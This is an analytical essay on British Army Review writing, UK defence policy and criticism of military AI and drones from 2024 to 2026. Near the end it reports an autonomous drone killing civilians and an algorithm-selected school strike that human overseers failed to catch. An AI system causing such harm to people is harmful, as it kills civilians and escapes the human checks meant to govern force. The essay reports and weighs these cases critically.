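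A headquarters exercise also shows more about planning than about whether weapons would get past Russian jamming, which was Crossfield's concern. Brunton's warning has held up well. Walker said the Army had signed a £100 million radio contract in January 2026 because Asgard "is only as good as the networks that feed it".

Another headquarters experiment, Project Convergence, produced similar results. Walker reported in 2025 that the corps had cut the time to engage a target from 16 minutes to four and could kill ten times as many targets in a day. He presented these figures separately from Asgard's, so the two should not be combined.

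### A Ukrainian pilot's account

In the same winter 2024 issue, Illya Sekirin (Serikin on the contents page) described a war fought with much simpler equipment. Sekirin, a volunteer, had flown drones in combat in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions. His highest praise went to the DJI Mavic 3, a consumer drone that costs about $2,000. Russia's main reconnaissance drone costs at least $87,000 and is larger and louder. Ukrainians also fitted anti-tank warheads to first-person-view drones, which cost $350 to $450 each and could reach targets up to 22 km away. He saw a longer-range military drone in his area only once, and the Russians shot it down on its first mission.

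AI plays no part in the fighting Sekirin describes. Walker and Williams wrote that Ukraine used algorithms to find and strike targets, and this may well have been true in other units or at higher headquarters. At his level, people flew the drones, and the main dangers were jamming and slow military procurement.

He did want AI in the future, to coordinate a separate drone force that could break through a fortified line by sending 40,000 drones in waves against an area 10 km wide and 20 km deep. Nobody had yet designed the software, and until it existed people would have to fly the drones remotely. At $500 each, the drones would cost $20 million, about the price of two American tanks, but that figure leaves out the pilots, launch crews and aircraft needed to relay signals. He didn't say who would approve targets once software controlled the drones. His best evidence was a much smaller attack,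 in which four Russian soldiers and eight drones captured a position from 13 Ukrainians and killed seven of them.

### What Owen disputes

William F. Owen's "Arrested (Force) Development", also in issue 190, challenges how armies decide what to buy. He thinks it foolish to predict the next war or to claim that "warfare is transforming". He argues that planners should start with the budget and build the best force it allows. He wants them to compare equipment by cost, weight and complexity, because searching for the most capable weapon hides what the army must give up to buy it. He blames poor choices mainly on people who resist change or hold opinions without evidence, though he concedes that his examples of such opinions are anecdotal.

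Owen never mentions AI or discusses who should decide to use force. He considers communications the most important purchase an army makes, which supports Brunton, and he recommends systems that shoot down incoming missiles and drones. His evidence is mostly rough prices. For example, he calculates that a gun firing 300 shells a day at £4,500 each uses £1.35 million of ammunition daily, so a 30-day stock costs £40.5 million per gun. This matters for Asgard because Walker said that the corps's rate of attack was now limited only by the munitions available. If so, faster software will make the Army run out sooner, unless it buys many more munitions or needs fewer for each target.

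Owen's rule that an army can re-equip only with "well-understood extant technology" is harder to apply to AI. The technologies Cornwell listed would partly meet it, since he described them as already on sale. Asgard fits the rule less easily, because Walker says it changes every eight to twelve weeks.

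## 2025 and 2026: education, Ukraine and the dispute over safeguards

In summer 2025, CHACR staff argued in *Carpe Momentum*, issue 192 of The British Army Review, that armies which recognise a great change early gain an advantage over those that resist it. They listed drones alongside muskets, tanks, bombers and nuclear submarines as examples. Their position was nearly the opposite of Owen's, who had warned armies against betting on a transformation of war.

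CHACR's director, Andrew Sharpe, hoped that seizing such a moment might help double or triple combat effectiveness, as Walker had asked. He was thinking of a change in energy rather than AI, and imagined formations with electric vehicles and laser weapons that needed almost no fuel or ammunition. Only the soldiers would then need supplies, and he asked what would happen if the Army cut their numbers or removed them too.

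### "Rise of the Machines"

Major Gareth Eason, CHACR's executive officer, wrote the essay on drones, a word he used for every uncrewed system in the air, on land or at sea. His main example was a small attack in Ukraine's Kharkiv region in late 2024, in which the 13th National Guard Brigade used uncrewed machines for reconnaissance, fire support and the assault itself, with almost no risk to its own soldiers.

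Eason valued drones mainly as substitutes for things Ukraine lacked. They break up Russian assaults before they reach the front line, hunt Russian reconnaissance drones and strike energy sites deep inside Russia. He thought armies that struggle to recruit could use them in the same way. He wrote that Germany's King Tiger tank destroyed about ten Shermans for each King Tiger lost, but the Allies had hundreds more Shermans. He therefore wanted armies to reorganise their units to include drones "at scale and in all shapes and sizes". He accepted that drones could not take and hold ground and still needed skilled soldiers to control and maintain them.

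He wrote less about AI. He said the technology to "automate killing" and let machines pick their own targets already existed, and asked how long it would be until human and machine were "entirely decoupled". He saw this chiefly as another way to keep soldiers out of danger and did not say who would be responsible for a mistake. He worried about an enemy with the same tools. In late 2024 people reported hundreds of drones over American military bases, and the FBI could not establish who was flying them.

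*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. This was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement.

Eason's evidence is better on drones than on autonomy. He quoted a Ukrainian parliamentary committee chair's figure that drones caused more than 70 per cent of casualties, yet he called artillery and infantry the predominant forces, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. He also cited fibre-optic drones as a sign of how fast the technology was moving. A pilot steers these through a cable so that jamming can't break the link, which makes them an improvement in remote control rather than autonomy.

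### What muskets, tanks and bombers can show

Professor Matthias Strohn, CHACR's head of historical analysis, pointed out that early firearms were heavy, slow and inaccurate. The longbow was in many ways the better weapon for centuries. Firearms spread anyway because they became affordable and an untrained man could learn to use one quickly. Their spread is the closest parallel in the issue to the cheap drones Sekirin praised, which also let an army equip large numbers of people. It also suggests that a new weapon can take a long time to change armies, since the musket appeared in the 16th century and France did not raise its mass army of about a million men until 1793.

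Strohn's account of the tank is the strongest support for thinking ahead. On the tank's first day in battle, in September 1916, Britain assembled 36, but at most 27 joined the fighting, and the Germans destroyed nine. The Treaty of Versailles later barred Germany from having tanks, so its officers wrote chapters on tank warfare into their manuals and practised with cardboard shapes mounted on cars. In 1940 Germany attacked in the west with 2,439 tanks against 4,204 enemy tanks, many of them better armed and armoured. It won partly because it had concentrated its tanks in ten divisions instead of spreading them among the infantry.

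Professor Andrew Stewart, CHACR's head of conflict research, drew a different lesson from the bomber. The Second World War showed that bombers were effective only for a side that first won control of the air, although the politician Stanley Baldwin had warned in 1932 that the bomber would "always get through". AI has a similar precondition, since software that ranks targets is of little use to a headquarters whose radios an enemy can jam, as Brunton and Crossfield had feared in 2024.

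These cases have an obvious weakness as a guide to AI, because they were picked from inventions already known to have mattered. Stewart's own articles include some that didn't, such as two that Germany seized on for very little gain. Germany planned 1,500 Type XXI submarines, which were far faster underwater than any rival, but it completed 118, put two into service and used neither in combat. It also fielded the first jet fighter, in numbers too small to matter.

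Muskets, tanks and bombers could not choose what to attack, so their history can't settle who should decide once software can. The German army also had two decades to think about a machine that changed slowly. The Ministry of Defence's 2026 *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*, by contrast, said the forces must revise their assumptions about AI every six months. It noted that the best AI score on one very hard academic test had risen from about 9% in January 2025 to almost 60%. History supports preparing early and working out how to use a new weapon, but it offers little evidence about which AI systems will prove useful or how much an army can safely leave to them.

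### Teaching officers to think alongside AI

The next issue of the British Army Review, *Mobilising Minds for the 21st Century Fight* (2025), was about professional military education, the courses in which soldiers study war and command. According to Major General Chris Barry, Director Land Warfare, some 1,800 officers take the Army's land courses each year.

Walker wrote in his foreword that he wanted these courses to prepare people to "think and analyse alongside" AI. He thought commanders would have to manage the risk of overwhelming information as much as the risk of overwhelming force. He did not explain what officers should know about AI or which judgements they should still make themselves.

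Brigadier Mike Cornwell wrote in "Tech a Tough Test to Crack" that officers can't easily work out tactics for machines they have never used, but that if the courses wait for the machines, Britain will have "a 20th century army partially equipped for the twenty first". He admitted that, as a former commander of armoured troops, he had struggled with the new ideas and instinctively looked for what would stay the same.

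His solution was for teachers to make informed guesses about the equipment an army would have in three to five years, using projects such as Asgard, and set problems on that basis. He wanted more time for four subjects:

- fighting in three dimensions, including from the land into other domains;
- manoeuvre in the electromagnetic spectrum and cyberspace;
- protection;
- deception, which he wanted planners to start with instead of treating as a "tick box".

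Cornwell also identified a human problem that the Army's equipment plans tend to leave out. Soldiers have always taken extreme risks largely because their comrades were beside them. A drone operator may be alone, under fire, and able to see the rest of the platoon only as icons on a screen. Cornwell never mentioned AI by name. He wrote that combat still has "people at the heart of every decision and action", but as a fact about war, not a rule about who must approve a strike. He relied on experience and argument, and gave no results from a course that had tried his approach.

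Major General Peter Rowell, who ran the Defence Academy, showed why the courses might struggle to keep up. He wrote that the academy could update its lessons freely, but if a new subject meant giving less time to an old one, several parts of defence had to agree at meetings held twice a year. The Chief of the Defence Staff wanted the forces to rethink AI altogether about that often. Brigadier Jim Taylor, head of personnel policy, wanted courses to be a safe place to fail, where officers could learn to adapt when the technology breaks down.

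The issue's most useful essay on AI is about critical thinking. It is by Lieutenant Colonel Katie Yardley, chief of staff of a course for reserve officers, who was studying for a doctorate in occupational psychology. She saw large language models as an opportunity and a threat. The threat was that officers might fall into "passive acceptance" of what an AI recommends, without asking whether it is valid, biased or ethical, and gradually lose the habit of independent thought. She suspected that conventional assessment made this worse by rewarding success within a fixed framework.

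Yardley wrote that critical thinking was "often assumed rather than explicitly taught". She based her remedies on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. She wanted officers to practise attacking their own plans, imagine that a plan had failed and explain why, and study misleading arguments to recognise them later.

Her evidence comes from general psychology and from past failures, such as the intelligence on Iraqi weapons in 2003, when agencies favoured reports that fitted what they already believed. She cites no test of officers working with AI, so her warning about it is plausible but unproven. The warning is relevant to Asgard, whose faster pace leaves an officer less time for slow thinking about each target.

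### Ukraine and the missing breakthrough

The journal then turned towards NATO. The British Army's announcement of the winter 2025 issue, *NATO expects...*, included a passage in which Sharpe called a fully operational corps the real test of Britain's contribution to the alliance. The announcement does not mention AI. A 2026 article by Major Laurence Thomson, *Re-establishing the Corps Level of Warfare in the British Army*, had the same focus. In the abstract, Thomson writes that the headquarters of the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps has to make the best of its existing force while it modernises its equipment and adopts "emerging technology", but names no particular technology.

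"Breaching the Line", in issue 197 of The British Army Review (spring 2026), dealt with the war in Ukraine directly. Its public abstract describes the problem but leaves the solution to the full article. After four years of war, neither side was close to an operational breakthrough. Each could win tactical successes, but neither could exploit them, hold meaningful gains and force the other to negotiate. The abstract mentions that many people champion the innovations on Ukraine's battlefields, but it doesn't discuss uncrewed systems.

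It draws a comparison with the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. British observers filled thousands of pages with accurate reports of trenches, barbed wire and artillery, but the First World War still "consume[d] a generation", which suggests that an army can foresee what the next war will be like without knowing how to win it.

Earlier contributors help to explain the deadlock. Bowder argued in 2023 that sensors and precision weapons make a large force easy to find and hit, and an attacker has to gather a large force to push through a gap. Eason described Ukrainian drones stopping assaults before they reached the front line. Cheap drones may therefore help the defender more than the attacker, at least for now. The all-drone assault Eason described doesn't contradict this, because it took a single position, and both armies have failed to build on successes of that kind.

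Tanks had the same trouble at Cambrai in 1917. The British broke through the German line, but Strohn noted that machines built to support infantry were nearly useless for continuing the advance, and designers had to produce lighter, faster models. If the parallel holds, the Army should judge its drones by whether they can keep an advance going for days, as well as by how many targets they hit.

### What the Strategic Defence Review asked for

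The government published its Strategic Defence Review in June 2025 and accepted all 62 recommendations. The Review put NATO first. European Security & Defence's *The SDR and the British Army* (2025) explained that the Army was to provide two divisions for the alliance's reserve corps and keep its troops in Poland and Estonia.

The Review also called for much greater use of autonomy and AI. It suggested that crewed vehicles should make up about 20 per cent of the Army's equipment and control a further 40 per cent, consisting of reusable machines such as drones. The remaining 40 per cent would be single-use items, including shells, missiles and one-way attack drones. A Digital Targeting Web was to connect sensors and weapons across all the armed forces in 2027.

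The Review and the journal largely agree on equipment. Eason wanted drones in every unit's structure, and the year before, Cornwell had put them first on his list of equipment to buy. The Review was more exact about proportions. Yardley and Cornwell paid more attention to whether officers would know how to use the resulting force, and "Breaching the Line" raised the harder question of whether an army equipped this way could win a campaign.

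Outside analysts have since made a similar point about the targeting web. In RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, Noah Sylvia thought the idea was strong but that its success depended on organisations and trust as well as technology. In RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026, Sylvia, Robert Tollast and Matthew Savill recommended changes in culture and in who holds authority to strike. They also called for robust legal and ethical safeguards to balance the extra speed.

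Walker, who did not want to wait, said in the UK Defence Journal's *Army chief sets 2027 war test for UK armoured plans* that the Army had to transform what it had now and become "software defined, not hardware confined". Funding came later, in the Defence Investment Plan of June 2026. Cole and Wilkinson wrote that the plan would put more than $6.6 billion into autonomous systems by 2030.

### How far the journal's ideas travel

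The clearest link between British Army Review and policy is that the same people work on both. Cornwell ran the Army's future force development while he wrote about it, and Walker set the priorities that his foreword described. These articles show policy reaching the journal, but they are poor evidence that the journal influences policy.

Fellowships are a second link with RUSI. Major Paul Goodall, the Army's visiting fellow at RUSI, wrote in issue 192 about managing electricity on the battlefield, and drew on a paper by Watling and Sylvia, both of RUSI. Thomson had held the Chief of the General Staff's fellowship there and then worked at the corps headquarters he wrote about. RUSI also lists Thomson's article and "Breaching the Line" on its website, where readers outside the Army can find them.

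Students on the intermediate staff course wrote for issue 193, as did people who run the course, so the colleges do supply authors. That doesn't show that the 1,800 officers who take staff courses each year read their articles.

Articles in the journal have also been cited, though the known citations come from people close to it. *Mission Command* (Turrell, 2023), a CHACR briefing on how commanders delegate decisions, cited English and Elrick's wargaming article from issue 185. Major Luke Turrell was then CHACR's executive officer, the post Eason later held. CHACR has also noted that Andrew Monaghan, a writer on Russia, followed an article in the journal with an essay for the magazine *Engelsberg Ideas*, but this doesn't show whether anyone acted on his argument.

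Proving that an essay influenced policy would require a decision-maker who credited it or a policy change with no earlier source. Eason's essay has neither. His call for drones throughout the force resembles the 2025 Defence Review's, but the Army had planned since January 2022 to build robots into its formations. The Review may not have influenced Eason either. Stewart wrote in the same issue "irrespective of what the 2025 Defence Review delivers", which suggests that the contributors finished before it came out. The resemblance more likely arose because everyone was watching the war in Ukraine.

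### The dispute over safeguards

By autumn 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Wes Streeting had become defence secretary after two changes in one summer, as Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) recounted. The new government kept the same direction on AI. On 24 August Burnham agreed a deal that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

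Georgia Cole and Isabella Wilkinson responded in October in *War on the Rocks*, an American defence publication. They argued that Britain was integrating military AI at full speed with "no brakes". They did not oppose the technology, but wanted mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use it. They thought that without these, rapid investment might undermine the security it is meant to provide.

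Their most troubling case was an American strike on a school during the war in Iran. An algorithm reportedly identified the target from out-of-date data, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. United Nations investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime. This is close to the passive acceptance Yardley had described a year earlier, though the consequences were far more serious than a poor staff paper. Because the case involves another country's forces, it shows how a human check can fail but doesn't establish how well British checks work.

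Iain Overton of Action on Armed Violence, a British charity that monitors the harm explosive weapons do to civilians, made several related charges:

- AI is becoming harder to understand as its use in targeting grows, which threatens accountability and human control, he warned in October (Overton (2026), in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*).
- The forces are adopting it behind a wall of secrecy, with weak safeguards and a heavy reliance on private contractors (Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*).
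- The Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm, even as it plans autonomous targeting (Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*).

The last charge matters most for judging the others, because if the Ministry doesn't record the civilians its strikes harm, it can't show whether AI has made those strikes more or less accurate.

Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* gave two examples of looser oversight. Ministers gave a new £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". The Ministry also replaced its AI ethics panel with an "Expert Advisory Group". Both changes favour speed, but neither proves that the Ministry has dropped its legal or safety checks on weapons. The exemptions might cover little more than purchasing rules, and the new group could still advise on ethics.

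Critics also disagree about dependence on the United States. Cole and Wilkinson expected it to continue and reported fears in Westminster of an American "kill switch". Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, was more hopeful that Britain could develop its own AI without giving up the alliance. Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield* covered a parliamentary report whose criticism was the opposite of Overton's. The report had found that Britain was moving too slowly, with an underdeveloped defence AI industry and too few skilled people.

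The government set out its position before this criticism appeared. In the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), ministers promised to adopt AI "at pace and scale" while upholding the "standards, values and norms" of British society. They argued that hostile states would also use AI and that Britain must not give them a vital advantage. The Ministry's later rules keep a human responsible for every use of AI. This answers the charge about human control in principle, but not the charges about secrecy, contractors or civilian harm, which concern what outsiders can check.

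The journal's essays address some of this. Yardley explained why a human check can fail, and Haden admitted in 2024 that operators get only a few weeks a year to find faults in their targeting software. Crossfield also worried about foreign supply, but he was concerned about a blockade of chip factories rather than an ally withdrawing access. He also wanted software developers inside fighting units, which might reduce the Army's reliance on contractors. Wright, by contrast, presented companies simply as partners who made his project work. Military authors are in a weak position to complain about secrecy, since a commanding officer must clear their articles. In 2025, Eason, Walker, Cornwell and Yardley all wrote about the Army's future with drones or AI, but none discussed how it would count the civilians it killed by mistake.
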